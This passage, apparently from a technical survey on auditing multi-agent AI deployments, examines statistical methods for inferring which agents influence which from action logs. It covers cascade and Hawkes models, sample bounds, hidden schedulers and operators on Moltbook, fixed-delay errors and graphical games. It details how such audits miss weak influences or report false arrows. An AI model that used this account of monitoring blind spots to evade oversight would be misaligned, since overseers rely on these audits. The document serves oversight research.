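| Orchestrator whose other worker is 9 times faster | 0.10 | 130,321 |
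| Pipeline in which the first agent starts 90 per cent | 0.05 | 2.3 million |
| Orchestrator whose other worker is 99 times faster | 0.01 | 1.6 billion |

The last system would need about 20 million times as many episodes as the first, if the bound reflected the true requirement.

The printed formula also gives fewer episodes than the proof needs. One step requires λd to be at most C_min² × ε / (36K(2 − ε)), where K combines constants from the smoothness and boundedness conditions. The first term should therefore include K², but the formula omits it. This omission makes the result depend on the unit of time. Converting the same log from minutes to hours would multiply the first term by 60⁶, or about 47 billion. For exponential delays with a weakest rate of 0.5, k₃ is at least 2 and K is over 300, so including K² brings the total to more than two quadrillion episodes.

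No audit will have billions of episodes, but the bound is sufficient rather than necessary, and its inequalities allow for the worst case at every step. It therefore doesn't show whether 5,000 episodes are enough. For a log of that size, it would be misleading to write in an audit report that "the method comes with a recovery guarantee".

### What the simulations used

Daneshmand and colleagues used hundreds or thousands of episodes in their simulations. They generated networks of 128 agents, designed to resemble social networks, and drew each arrow's rate at random from between 0.5 and 1.5. They then simulated episodes, fitted the model and checked whether it recovered exactly the right parents for a chosen agent. They repeated this with 100 independent sets of episodes to estimate the probability of success.

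To test the logarithm, they chose agents with three parents but different numbers of candidates, and set the number of episodes to

n = 10 × β × d × log p,

with β running up to 2. In the version with 6, 26 and 40 candidates that Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues plot, β = 1 corresponds to 54, 98 and 111 episodes, and β = 2 to twice as many. The success curves for different numbers of candidates lined up well, as they should if the requirement grows with log p. On chains, stars and trees with up to 363 candidates, the tests used no more than about 50 episodes, and the curves lined up there too.

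The curves differed noticeably as the number of parents, d, increased from one to three, even though the formula for n already includes a factor of d. The number of episodes needed therefore does not seem to be proportional to d, but three values are too few to say whether it grows as the square or the cube.

In another test they fixed the log at 150 episodes and increased the penalty. The success probability levelled off below 1, which they attribute to the small number of episodes. They also compared their penalised fit with First-Edge and with NetRate, the unpenalised fit from 2011, on logs of 500 to 2,500 episodes. The penalised fit generally had the highest F1 score. F1 measures partial correctness, so a graph with a high score can still contain some false arrows.

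These results are encouraging, but the conditions favoured the method. The simulated episodes came from exactly the model that the fit assumes, and the arrows were very strong. In the tests of exact recovery on the 128-agent networks, the observation window was 5 time units, so even an arrow with the lowest rate, 0.5, would take effect within the window 92 per cent of the time if the parent acted at the start. Arrows between agents that ignore most of what they read, as on Moltbook, would be much weaker.

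An auditor could get a more relevant figure by simulating the system under audit. The auditor would choose a plausible graph with realistic rates and starting agents, generate logs as long as the real one, and count how often the fit recovers the graph. The result would still depend on the delay model, but it would use the auditor's own assumptions, which others can dispute, instead of the worst-case constants.

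### The weakest influence a log can reveal

An influence can be real and still too weak for the fit to find. With the smallest permitted penalty, the minimum rate that the theorem requires of a parent is

48 × √d × k₃ × (2 − ε) / (ε × C_min) × √(log p / n).

With the same illustrative values, the threshold for n episodes is about 1,311/√n per minute. For 10,000 episodes that is 13 per minute, so the guarantee would cover only arrows with an average delay of less than five seconds. For a million episodes it is 1.3 per minute, which corresponds to an average delay of 46 seconds. Halving the threshold takes four times as many episodes. Under Netrapalli and Sanghavi's bound, recovering every parent takes about 16 times as many episodes if the weakest parent's chance of success is halved.

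These thresholds come from a pessimistic bound, and a simple calculation gives a more practical one. Suppose A acted in 300 episodes, the log covers the ten minutes after each of these actions, and D never acted in that time. D then had 3,000 minutes in which to respond and did not. If the arrow from A to D had a rate of 0.001 per minute, the probability of no response in that time would be e^(−3), or about 5 per cent. The auditor can therefore rule out rates above 0.001 per minute with 95 per cent confidence, assuming exponential delays and independent episodes. In general, when D never responds, the upper limit on the rate is about 3 divided by the total waiting time.

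An influence just below this limit would prompt D within ten minutes in about 1 per cent of episodes. That may be negligible if D is choosing a variable name, but it could be serious if D is deciding whether to copy credentials. An audit that finds no influence of A on D should therefore state the limit, for example "any influence of A on D is weaker than one response in a hundred episodes". If the audit clears every pair of agents, it should give the limit for the pair with the least waiting time, though there may be no useful limit for that pair.

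### When a thousand episodes are worth ten

The proofs assume that episodes are independent, which is false when agents share memory. If one agent saves a plan after the first episode and the others load it at the start of each of the next fifty, those fifty episodes largely repeat the consequences of a single event.

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. If episodes come in batches of m, and the correlation between episodes in the same batch is ρ, then n episodes contain about as much information as

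n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Suppose an operator runs 1,000 episodes and clears the agents' memory after every 100. With a correlation of 0.1, the log is worth about 92 independent episodes. If the agents replay the saved plan exactly, the correlation is 1 and the log is worth 10. The correction strictly applies to averages, but the proofs depend on averages over episodes, so it is a reasonable rough guide.

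Shared memory can also produce false arrows. Suppose A writes a note in one episode and D acts on it in the next, in which A does nothing. The model must attribute D's action to an agent that acted earlier in the same episode, so it will draw an arrow to D from whichever agent went first. More episodes of this kind make the false arrow look more certain.

Dependence between observations does less harm when the log records what links them. Pouget-Abadie and Horel allow successive rounds of one episode to depend on each other, because in their model the next round depends on the past only through which agents are active now, which the log records. Similarly, an auditor could log the contents of the shared memory at the start of each episode and include them in the model. Otherwise the safest approach is to clear the memory between episodes. If the log already exists, an auditor can fit the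 model to each batch separately and put more trust in arrows that appear in several batches.

### A board that everyone reads

If 1,200 agents all read a shared message board and any post can affect any reader, each agent may have up to 1,199 parents, so the graph is no longer sparse. With d = 1,199, even a requirement of d log N comes to about 8,500 episodes before constants, and d³ log N comes to about 12 billion.

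Pouget-Abadie and Horel's guarantee still holds when an agent has many weak parents alongside a few strong ones, but the error it allows grows with the combined strength of the weak parents. Suppose three agents each influence D with a strength of 0.3, and 1,000 others each do so with a strength of 0.001. The weak influences add up to 1.0, more than the 0.9 from the strong ones, so the guarantee is of little use.

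A better solution is to add the board to the graph as if it were another agent. Each author then has an arrow to the board, and the board has an arrow to each reader, which makes at most 2,400 arrows instead of about 1.4 million. An agent that reads only the board has one parent. The board has many parents, but the auditor doesn't need to infer them statistically if the log records who wrote to the board. The board's many readers don't raise Netrapalli and Sanghavi's requirement, which, as they point out, depends on how many arrows lead into an agent and not on how many lead out.

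This works only if the log records both reads and writes. If the writes are missing, the board becomes an unlogged cause that affects every agent, and if the reads are missing, the auditor can't tell whether or when a post reached D. The model also allows each point in the graph to act only once per episode, while a busy board changes many times. An auditor could give each recurring section of the board its own point, such as one for assignments and one for requests for help. Adding twenty such points to 1,200 candidates would barely change the number of episodes needed, because that number grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

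The resulting graph is a star with the board at its centre, so the incoherence margin for D depends largely on how much faster the other readers respond. The margin is also zero if the same agent writes the first post in every episode, because that agent then precedes every one of D's actions, just as the board does. With a hundred authors taking turns, each precedes only about 1 per cent of D's actions.

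The auditor mainly wants to know which author influenced D, and even a correct arrow from the board to D does not identify that author. If the read records show that D opened posts by only five authors, the auditor can treat each author's posts as a separate candidate and fit D's rates with five candidates instead of 1,199.

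## Causes outside the log

The guarantees so far assume that the log contains every cause of an agent's actions. When it doesn't, a longer log can make a wrong answer look more certain.

### One unlogged trigger, two false arrows

Suppose an unlogged scheduler triggers two agents, i and j, which never read each other's output. Agent i acts after an exponential delay with rate a, and agent j after an independent exponential delay with rate b. The log records only i and j, so time is measured from the first action by either agent, and the model treats the agent that took it as the source of the episode.

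In the episodes where j acts first, agent i's delay is still running. Because the delay is exponential, the remaining wait has the same distribution as a fresh delay with rate a, however long the delay has already lasted. The gap between j's action and i's therefore averages 1/a. Since j is the only candidate, the fitted rate from j to i is 1 divided by the average gap. This rate converges to a, the scheduler's own rate on i. By the same argument, the episodes where i acts first produce an arrow from i to j with rate b, although the true rate of both arrows is zero.

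More data bring the estimate closer to the wrong value, a. The estimate is typically within about 10 per cent of a after 100 episodes in which j goes first, and within about 1 per cent after 10,000.

A penalty shrinks the false arrow without removing it. Agent j goes first in a share b/(a + b) of the episodes, so with penalty λ the rate from j to i converges to

1 / (1/a + λ(a + b)/b).

If both true rates from the scheduler are 1 and the penalty is 0.1, this is 1/1.2, or about 0.83, in each direction. With a penalty of 1, it is still about 0.33.

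No statistical method could correct this from the same two columns of times. Imagine a second system in which j does prompt i at rate a, i does prompt j at rate b, and j starts a share b/(a + b) of the episodes. Every possible log has exactly the same probability under both systems. The only clue to the scheduler is a match between the fitted rates and how often each agent goes first. Under the scheduler, the agent that responds faster also goes first more often, so if the fitted rates are 2 from j to i and 1 from i to j, i starts two-thirds of the episodes. If the influence were real, there would be no reason to expect this match. An auditor who finds it should suspect a common trigger, but a mismatch rules out only a trigger of this simple kind.

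The number of false arrows grows with the size of the team. If the scheduler triggers m agents, each at a rate of 1, the fit produces an arrow between every ordered pair, each with a rate of 2/m. For 40 agents, that is 1,560 false arrows with a rate of 0.05 each. A penalty of 0.1 lowers these rates to about 0.042 but, in the long run, removes none of the arrows. If the log included the scheduler, this would be the orchestrator's star, with the scheduler as each agent's only parent and an incoherence margin of 0.5 for each pair of workers.

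### What can act as the hidden trigger

*Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) describes two kinds of confounding as nearly ubiquitous among people in social networks: similar people form ties with each other, and people with ties share surroundings that affect them both. Agent deployments have equivalents of both kinds.

| Hidden cause | How it can look like influence | Record that would expose it |
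|---|---|---|
| Same base model | agents given similar inputs independently make the same unusual choice | model and version behind each agent |
| Shared prompt or schedule | agents change behaviour together, or always act in the same order | prompts with their dates of change, and wake-up times |
| Same news or price feed | fast agents seem to prompt slow ones | each item the feed delivered, and when |
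| Human operator | accounts that one person runs seem to prompt each other | the operator's commands and list of accounts |
| Unlogged agent | agents that it influences seem to influence each other | its own log, or traffic at a shared gateway |

An operator already has the prompts and the schedule, so they are easy to store with the action log. A human's private instructions and the activity of an agent on somebody else's machine are harder to record. Even the investigators of the OpenAI message board had no record of some communication outside it.

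### Hidden causes on Moltbook

Moltbook gives a rough idea of how strong these causes can be. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) analysed 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the site's first 40 days. Agents that join the site install a scheduled task. From 5 February, this task fetched an instruction file from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and carried it out step by step. The researchers identified six changes from archived copies of the site's instruction files and compared activity before and after each.

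After a change on 8 February capped what new agents could do on their first day, the average number of first-day actions fell by 88 per cent, from 33 to 4. Around 1 March, a redesigned file included an instruction not to post just because some time had passed, and posts fell from about 33,900 a day to 17,600. The exact effects are uncertain because these comparisons have no control group and some changes were introduced together. But thousands of agents changed their behaviour at the same time, and the cause was a file that does not appear in any log of posts and comments. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute what stayed the same, such as a flattering tone and uniform vocabulary, to the underlying models.

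Two agents can share a schedule even when the site as a whole has no common rhythm. Eziz looked for a common four-hour rhythm in about 220,000 comments and found hardly any. On a scale from 0 (comments spread evenly over the cycle) to 1 (all comments at the same point in it), the result was 0.03, so no single clock was setting off the whole site. But if one agent wakes every four hours on the hour and another wakes ten minutes later, they will always act in the same order, however evenly the other agents are spread over the cycle.

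*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports the clearest sign of a hidden operator. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, about 32 per cent of the total in the site's early period, almost all of them on 5 February. At least two of the four commented on each of 877 posts, with a median gap of 12 seconds. The timing makes the accounts seem to respond to each other. Li concludes that one person ran all four with a script that went through posts in sequence. The comments were more varied than usual, which Li acknowledges may point to several operators, but a shared script or plan still seems much more likely than four agents independently deciding to answer each other.

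Li also tries to estimate how much of the site's activity was human-influenced, but the evidence is weaker. The method divides the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by their average. Li classes accounts with ratios below 0.5 as autonomous, because a scheduled agent should post regularly, and those with ratios above 1 as human-influenced. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent fell in the first group and 54.8 per cent in the second. But an automated agent with exponentially distributed gaps has a ratio of exactly 1, on the boundary of the human-influenced group. *Autoreflection* (2026) lists other reasons an agent might post irregularly, including mentions that wake it, retries after an error and a laptop shutting down.

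Zerhoudi and colleagues interpret irregular timing in the opposite way to Li, as a sign of automation. Of the 100 most active agents still running at the end of their study, 99 were irregular, with rapid bursts of activity separated by long pauses. They mostly measured posts and comments together, whereas Li used only posts, so the measurements could both be right even though the interpretations conflict.

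Li's main check on the method was a 44-hour shutdown, after which operators had to reconnect their agents. One passage reports that human-influenced accounts came back first. Another attributes a high share of regular accounts in the following days to scheduled agents resuming before their operators did. These claims cannot both be right. Li also found no association between the timing classes and either the content of posts or the accounts' owners. I would therefore not use the 54.8 per cent figure as an estimate of human control.

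A shared incentive can also make agents act alike. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *MoltNet* that on 9 February, 96 per cent of all posts on the site were for a single token-trading protocol. Each of these posts contained the same kind of machine-readable code. Some agents may have copied others, and operators may have told theirs to collect tokens, but an auditor cannot separate these causes using the posting times. Feng and colleagues count about 356,000 protocol posts on 9 February, whereas Zerhoudi and colleagues put the surge on 11 and 12 February, at 149,000 posts a day. At least one of their archives must be missing posts or have the wrong dates for them.

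### Similar agents tend to be connected

An auditor might hope to avoid these problems by considering only pairs of agents with a known channel between them. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, show that this can make a different problem worse. Suppose that each agent has a hidden trait that affects both what it does and whom it is connected to. Then j's past behaviour is related to i's later behaviour through the path

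j's behaviour ← j's trait → connection ← i's trait → i's behaviour.

Once we know that i and j are connected, their traits are probably similar, so j's behaviour provides information about i's trait and hence about what i will do next, even though no arrow in this path runs from j's behaviour to i's. For example, two agents might have a channel because both work on payment code, and both might open the same obscure file for that reason too.

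Shalizi and Thomas prove that in this situation no analysis of the observed data can separate influence from similarity without further assumptions. Adjusting for i's own past behaviour does not block the path, and adjusting for recorded traits that fail to capture the hidden one does not block it either. Assuming that all relationships are linear does not solve the problem.

If i follows j but j does not follow i, a stronger association in the direction of the tie does not prove influence. In a simulation, 400 people each named one friend, and a hidden trait drove their behaviour with no influence between them. The association was still stronger in the direction of the tie in about 77 per cent of 5,000 runs, where an unbiased test would give 50 per cent. This can happen when the people named differ systematically from those who name them, and the trait affects behaviour differently at different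 levels. Among agents, a coordinator that everyone reads could easily have a different prompt and workload from its readers.

A complete record of what each agent read can still rule out arrows. The remaining pairs are harder to judge, because the reason two agents are connected may also be the reason they act alike.

Hidden traits are easier to account for in agents than in people. In Shalizi and Thomas's setting, influence becomes identifiable if the recorded variables capture everything through which the hidden trait affects behaviour, or everything through which it affects connections. Recording every relevant trait of a person is hopeless, but an operator chooses an agent's model, prompt, tools and often its contacts. If the operator assigned contacts by a rule that uses only recorded information, the second condition holds. A price feed that drives two agents could still create a false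 arrow between them, so the auditor needs a record of the feed too.

Another approach, which Shalizi and Thomas credit to Elwert and Christakis, uses a comparison agent. To study A's influence on B, the auditor finds a third agent with the same model, prompt and schedule as A, but whose output B cannot receive. If the third agent's actions predict B's as well as A's do, similarity is enough to explain the association. If A's actions predict B's much better, influence becomes more plausible. The comparison fails if A and B share a cause that the third agent lacks, such as an operator who instructs only those two.

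Shalizi and Thomas also suggest repeatedly splitting the population into two random halves and testing whether one half's past helps to predict the other's future. Under their assumptions, it helps on average only if some agents influence others. However, the test may need a lot of data, and it would not show which agents influence which. An unlogged scheduler would also invalidate the test, because the scheduler drives agents in both halves.

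### How large the error was on Facebook

These arguments show that observational estimates can be wrong, but not by how much. Eckles and Bakshy (2017), in *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, measured the error using an experiment that controlled whether people on Facebook saw links their friends had shared. For a small random sample of user-link pairs, Facebook withheld the friends' posts. Users who saw a friend's post went on to share the link 0.130 per cent of the time, compared with 0.019 per cent for users who would have seen a post had it not been withheld. Seeing a friend's post therefore made sharing 6.8 times as likely.

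Eckles and Bakshy then replaced the experimental control group, from whom posts had been withheld, with 677 million observations of people who simply had not been exposed to the link. A researcher without an experiment would have to use the same kind of comparison. These people were less likely to share the link anyway, partly because their friends had different interests. To adjust for this, Eckles and Bakshy estimated each user's probability of exposure from recorded characteristics and compared exposed and unexposed users with similar probabilities.

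| Adjusted for | Estimated effect on sharing | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.5 times as likely | 320% |
| Age and gender | 22.4 | 231% |
| Age, gender and general Facebook activity | 20.0 | 195% |
| The same, plus past sharing from 3,703 other websites | 11.6 | 71% |
| General characteristics, plus past sharing from the same website | 8.8 | 29% |
| All of these | 7.4 | just under 10% |
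| Experiment | 6.8 | – |

The full adjustment removed over 97 per cent of the bias, and its result was statistically indistinguishable from the experiment's. Adjusting for one closely related variable, how often a user had shared links from the same website, removed more of the bias than adjusting for thousands of less specific ones. For an agent audit, this suggests recording how often each agent took the same kind of action before the period under study, and giving less weight to general measures of its activity.

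That variable is least available for the behaviour an auditor is likely to care about most. For example, an agent that opens a credentials file may never have done so before. Eckles and Bakshy caution against extending their result to rare or new behaviours. More than 58 per cent of the exposures in their data involved the most popular tenth of websites, which had plenty of history.

The size of the error also depends on the measure. The 320 per cent figure is for the ratio of two small probabilities. The unadjusted estimate of the difference between them was 0.126 percentage points, only about 13 per cent above the experimental estimate of 0.111, because most of the sharing by exposed users was due to their friends. Because friends' influence on Facebook was real and strong, the study cannot show how often an observational method would report influence where there is none.

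### Background rates that change over time

The simplest statistical remedy is to include shared changes in activity in the model. In a Hawkes model, the constant background rate μ_i can be replaced with μ_i × g(t), where g(t) is a curve common to all the agents that rises and falls with the activity of the whole system. This could account for a daily cycle or the drop in posts on Moltbook around 1 March. With a constant background rate, a model fitted to data from both before and after that date might contain false arrows between agents because they were all busy in the same weeks.

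The remedy assumes that hidden causes change more slowly than agents respond to each other. A curve that changes from hour to hour cannot account for a script that posts from four accounts within a minute. If the curve can change from second to second, it can also account for activity that agents caused in each other, since a burst of genuine replies raises the activity of the whole system. Sharing one curve across all agents can also fail, because a price feed that drives only the trading agents requires a separate curve.

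Adding a background rate to the cascade model helps in some versions of the scheduler example. It does not help when there are only two agents, because the log's clock starts at j's action, so the background rate for i and the arrow from j start at the same moment. The log determines only their sum. If the penalty applies only to arrows, the fit assigns the whole sum to the background and deletes the arrow, even if the arrow is real.

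With three or more agents, a long enough log gives the right graph, which has no arrows, provided the scheduler's delays are exponential. Agent i is then no more likely to act after five other agents have acted than after one, a pattern that a constant background rate fits exactly and positive arrows cannot. If most agents instead act about two minutes after the scheduler, i becomes likely to act at the same time as the others, and false arrows can return.

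### Separating broad causes from individual arrows

Sparse plus low-rank models rely on a difference in shape. Put the estimated influences in a matrix with a row for each agent affected and a column for each apparent source. Direct influences should be a few scattered entries, whereas a hidden cause that drives many agents should leave a broad pattern across the matrix. A matrix made from a small number of such patterns has low rank. The model writes the apparent influences as S + L, where S is sparse and L has low rank, and minimises

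misfit(S + L) + λ₁ × (sum of absolute entries of S) + λ₂ × (sum of singular values of L).

The singular values of L measure the strengths of its separate patterns, so the last term favours an L with few patterns. The auditor reads the arrows from S and treats L as the effect of hidden causes.

This works only if the two parts look different. A hidden operator who directs just two agents leaves one or two isolated entries, which the fit will show as arrows. Conversely, the arrows from a coordinator that influences every other agent fill one column of the matrix. That is a single broad pattern, so the fit may assign the coordinator's real influence to L. An auditor using this model to find a coordinator should therefore inspect L as well as S.

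Wang and Shojaie (2021), in *Causal Discovery in High-Dimensional Point Process Networks with Hidden Nodes*, also rely on hidden causes being broad, but they do not estimate a separate matrix for them. They use a Hawkes process to model neurons, only a fraction of which are usually recorded in an experiment. If the true influences on neuron i are β_i, an ordinary fit to the recorded neurons estimates β_i + b_i, where b_i is the part of the hidden neurons' effect that can be predicted from the recorded ones.

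To reduce b_i, the method divides the recorded activity into patterns of neurons firing together and ranks them by strength. It lowers every pattern stronger than the median to the median, applies the same transformation to the activity to be explained, and then runs an l1-penalised regression. A hidden cause that drives most of the network usually appears in the strongest patterns, so lowering them removes much of its effect. The method can be used without knowing how many hidden nodes there are, even if they outnumber the recorded nodes.

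The guarantee covers hidden causes that affect many of the p recorded nodes. The sum of the squared entries of b_i is then of order 1/p, and the estimates converge to the true influences. A cause that affects only a few nodes, such as the script behind the four Moltbook accounts, can leave a large error in a few entries. The theory also assumes constant background rates, which an edited instruction file would violate. Finally, it requires the total influence on any node, measured in extra events per earlier event, to stay below 1, which excludes a worker that always responds to its orchestrator.

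Wang and Shojaie compare their approach with an older method called HIVE, which estimates the pattern of hidden effects and removes it from the data. HIVE requires the number of hidden causes as an input and assumes that their effects are orthogonal to the influences among recorded nodes. If that assumption is false, HIVE can select arrows less accurately than a fit that ignores hidden causes.

### Finding the hidden node itself

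In *Causal Structure Learning in Hawkes Processes with Complex Latent Confounder Networks*, Jin and Huang (2025) try to detect hidden causes and place them in the graph. They divide time into short bins and count each agent's events in each bin. If a hidden process drives two agents, its contributions to their counts are proportional to each other, which lowers the rank of a matrix of covariances between those two agents and the others in the log. The algorithm searches for these drops in rank, adds a hidden node where it finds one, and then infers which agents and other hidden nodes the new node is connected to.

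They tested this on alarms from a mobile phone network whose true connections experts had established. They took five types of alarm and removed one from the data. The algorithm inferred a hidden node in its place and correctly linked that node to the two types the removed one had been causing.

The proof that the full graph can be recovered applies only when each hidden cause affects at least two logged agents and the log contains other agents for comparison. Any chains of hidden steps from the cause to those agents must have the same length and contain no loops. Every influence must decay at the same rate. A team that combines a monitor that answers within a second with a reviewer that takes ten minutes would violate this last condition, and Jin and Huang leave different decay rates to future work. Their simulations needed more data when some nodes were hidden.

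A less ambitious aim is to estimate how much influence there is without saying who influences whom. In *Central Limit Theorem for a Partially Observed Interacting System of Hawkes Processes*, Liu, Xu and Zhang (2026) estimate the share of possible arrows that exist in a large system when the analyst sees only some of the agents, and give a formula for the uncertainty. Their method assumes that all agents have the same constant background rate, that every arrow has the same strength, and that each possible arrow exists independently with the same probability. The last assumption does not hold for a team with an orchestrator.

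The estimate can also be badly wrong when there are no arrows. In one analysed case, the estimated share tends to 0 or 1 with equal probability as the system and the observation period grow. An auditor who applied it to agents that never influence each other could conclude that every agent influences every other.

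## Agents that choose, schedule and change

Even if the log includes every agent and every outside cause, the cascade model can still produce the wrong graph. The model assumes influence spreads like a contagion, but software often responds after a nearly fixed delay rather than a random one. Agents also decide simultaneously, change what they write without changing when they write it, and tell each other to stop.

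### Replies on a timetable

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes agent software that wakes each agent every 30 minutes by default and runs separate jobs at exact times. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), a scheduler prompted agents every 20 minutes to visit Moltbook, where they first answered comments on their posts. The delay between a comment and its reply depends mainly on when the agent receiving the comment next wakes. If both agents run every 20 minutes, the delay is nearly the same every time.

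Suppose agent 1 acts at minute 0 and prompts two others. Agent 2 always responds at minute 1 and agent 3 at minute 5, and neither reads the other. When agent 3 acts, it has been waiting five minutes since agent 1's action and four since agent 2's. With exponential delays, the fit for agent 3 therefore minimises

(5 + λ)a₁ + (4 + λ)a₂ − log(a₁ + a₂).

As in the pipeline where one agent started every episode, the fit assigns the whole rate to the candidate with the shorter wait. Without a penalty, the rate from agent 2 is 1/4 and the rate from agent 1 is zero, so the fit drops the true arrow from agent 1 and reports a false one from agent 2. A penalty of λ only lowers the false rate to 1/(4 + λ).

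Because every episode is the same, a longer log only makes the error look more certain. The best model with only the true arrow has a rate of 1/5, and each episode is 0.8 times as probable under that model as under the wrong one. After 100 episodes, the log is about five billion times as probable under the wrong graph as under the right one.

The power-law and Rayleigh families fail here in the same way. Each has one adjustable number per arrow, which sets both the typical delay and its spread, so neither can describe a delay of five minutes give or take a few seconds.

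Two kinds of model can fit the average delay and its spread separately. One uses a delay distribution with a parameter for each, such as a gamma or log-normal distribution. The other divides the possible delays into short intervals and estimates a rate for each interval. This keeps the fit convex, but with 20 intervals and 1,199 candidate influencers, it requires estimating 23,980 rates for each agent under study.

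Even flexible delays cannot separate a parent from a bystander if the timing between them is perfectly regular. If agent 2 always acts exactly one minute after agent 1, then "five minutes after agent 1" and "four minutes after agent 2" describe the same moment. The dependency condition of Daneshmand and colleagues excludes the same difficulty between two parents by ruling out parents that are "deterministically related".

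Small irregularities in response times can distinguish the two explanations. If each response time has a standard deviation of 6 seconds, the gap between agents 1 and 3 also varies by 6 seconds, but the gap between agents 2 and 3 varies by about 8.5 because it includes the variation in both responses. If the delays follow a bell curve, a model that can fit the spread will favour the true arrow by a factor of about 1,000 after 20 episodes. If agent 2's response varies by only 0.6 seconds, reaching a factor of 20 takes about 600 episodes.

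Episodes in which agent 2 stays silent and agent 3 acts anyway are better evidence. They also help the exponential model, but if they make up a tenth of the log, its fit restores the true arrow at a rate of 0.07 and still keeps the false one at 0.18.

### Checking the delays

Where a log links replies to messages, an auditor can start by dividing the 90th percentile of the reply delay by the median. This ratio is 1 for a fixed delay and 3.3 for an exponential one. In Eziz's Moltbook data, the median was 4.55 seconds and the 90th percentile was about 50 seconds, a ratio of 11. Mixing fast and slow agents also raises the ratio, so it is best to calculate it separately for each pair of agents with enough replies.

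A more general test uses time-rescaling residuals, which need no reply links. For each action by agent D, the auditor multiplies each candidate's fitted rate by the time since that candidate acted, then adds the results. If the model is right, these sums follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so about 39 per cent should be below 0.5 and 37 per cent above 1. When observation of an episode ends before D acts, the sum up to that point is only a lower limit.

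In the example with fixed delays, the residual is 1/4 × 4 = 1 in every episode. The average is exactly right, but the values should vary widely. A few episodes are enough to reject the model.

The usual version of this test can miss less obvious errors because it treats the fitted rates as the true ones. In *Asymptotically distribution-free goodness-of-fit testing for point processes*, Baars, Can and Laeven (2025) explain that fitted values usually match the data better than the true values would, so the test rejects wrong models too rarely. They propose a correction that makes the test's long-run behaviour the same for every model it covers. On records of Rocky Mountain spotted fever in Florida, the corrected test rejected a family of epidemic models that the usual tests had not rejected.

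The correction applies to a single long record and a model with a fixed list of parameters. In an l1-penalised fit, the list depends on the data, so an auditor should select the arrows using one part of the log, then refit and test them on another.

*Hawkes Processes with Variable Length Memory* (2025) describes a simpler procedure for use with many runs. It fits the model to all n runs but tests it on a random subset of about √n or n^(2/3) of them (31 or 100 for 1,000 runs). The random error in the fit is then much smaller than in the test, so it affects the result less, but a small subset also makes a poor model harder to detect. According to *Testing procedures based on maximum likelihood estimation for Marked Hawkes processes* (2024), the residual test cannot show how good a maximum-likelihood fit is if there is only one run.

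A model that passes any of these tests describes the times well, but its graph can still be false. For example, an unlogged scheduler can create false arrows between two agents, and the residuals will still be perfect if the scheduler's delays are exponential.

### Decisions recorded all at once

Some logs record no delays between agents' actions. For example, if ten agents vote on whether to approve a software release, the log may hold only the final votes. One approach is to treat each set of votes as the outcome of a game in which every agent's best choice depends on what certain others choose.

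Honorio and Ortiz (2012), in *Learning the Structure and Parameters of Large-Population Graphical Games from Behavioral Data*, study games with two options, written as +1 for yes and −1 for no. Agent i's payoff is

x_i × (Σ w_ij x_j − b_i),

where x_i is its choice, w_ij is the influence of agent j on it, and b_i is its own leaning towards no. The influence can be negative, so an agent may prefer to do the opposite of another. A set of choices is stable if no agent could do better by changing its own choice alone. Game theorists call this a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium.

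Three agents with no leanings of their own can influence each other in different ways and still have the same stable votes. If agents 2 and 3 both copy agent 1, a vote is stable when both agree with 1. If 2 copies 1 and 3 copies 2, a vote is stable when 2 agrees with 1 and 3 agrees with 2. In both systems, the only stable votes are unanimous. The same is true if all three agents copy each other, a third case that Honorio and Ortiz include.

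In this mixture model, each recorded vote is drawn at random from the stable votes with probability q, and from the unstable votes otherwise. The graph therefore affects the probability of a log only by determining which votes are stable. Each possible log is equally probable under all three graphs, so they cannot be distinguished however many votes are recorded.

But the graphs have different consequences for an auditor. If the auditor forces agent 2 to vote no while agent 1 votes yes, agent 3 will vote yes if it copies agent 1 and no if it copies agent 2. Agent 1 leads in the first two systems, but the third has no leader.

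An l1-penalised fit will still produce a graph, usually by running a separate logistic regression for each agent to predict its vote from the others'. The mixture is symmetric in the three agents, so the fit is too. If 90 per cent of votes are unanimous, the unpenalised regressions converge to six arrows with a weight of 1.65 each, whichever of the three graphs is true. A penalty shrinks all six weights equally. Honorio and Ortiz would prefer one of the two-arrow graphs because it is simpler, but that preference isn't evidence about which agent copies which.

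Records of how the agents reached their decision would provide more information. Suppose each agent copies once, makes a mistake 10 per cent of the time, and never revises its vote. If agent 3 copies agent 2 and agent 2 copies agent 1, then agent 3 disagrees with agent 2 in 10 per cent of votes and with agent 1 in 18 per cent. If agents 2 and 3 both copy agent 1, these percentages are reversed. But an auditor still could not tell from these votes whether a chain runs from agent 1 to agent 3 or from agent 3 to agent 1, provided the first agent is equally likely to vote yes or no.

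### Recovering the stable outcomes

An auditor can recover the set of stable outcomes. *Learning Graphical Games from Behavioral Data* (Ghoshal and Honorio, 2017) proves that l1-penalised logistic regression finds this set exactly, with high probability, from a number of votes of order d² log N, where d is the largest in-degree and N the number of agents. The proof doesn't need the incoherence condition because the goal isn't to recover the arrows. The inferred graph can include an arrow from an agent that has no influence, provided the stable outcomes stay the same.

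The d² rate requires a lot of noise. If the share of stable votes stays constant as the system grows, the number of votes needed is of order d⁴ log N instead. For 1,000 agents with at most three parents each, the two formulas give 62 and 560 votes before constants. The proof also assumes that every agent strictly prefers its choice in every stable outcome. With too little noise, the log repeats the same few votes and contains no evidence of how the agents behave otherwise. Ghoshal and Honorio also show that any method needs at least order d log N votes.

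The problem can become much harder when agents have more than two options. In *On the Sample Complexity of Learning Graphical Games*, Honorio (2016) considers a broader class of games that does not require strict preferences, and finds that order dN log² N votes are both sufficient and necessary when d is small. The number of votes needed then grows slightly faster than the number of agents, instead of with its logarithm.

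Knowing the stable outcomes helps with prediction. Ghoshal and Honorio mention earlier work that used them to identify the most influential US senators, defined as a small group whose votes force everyone else's. This definition differs from the interventional meaning of influence. In the example where agents 2 and 3 both copy agent 1, only one stable outcome includes a yes from agent 3, so agent 3 counts as forcing the others even though no agent responds to it.

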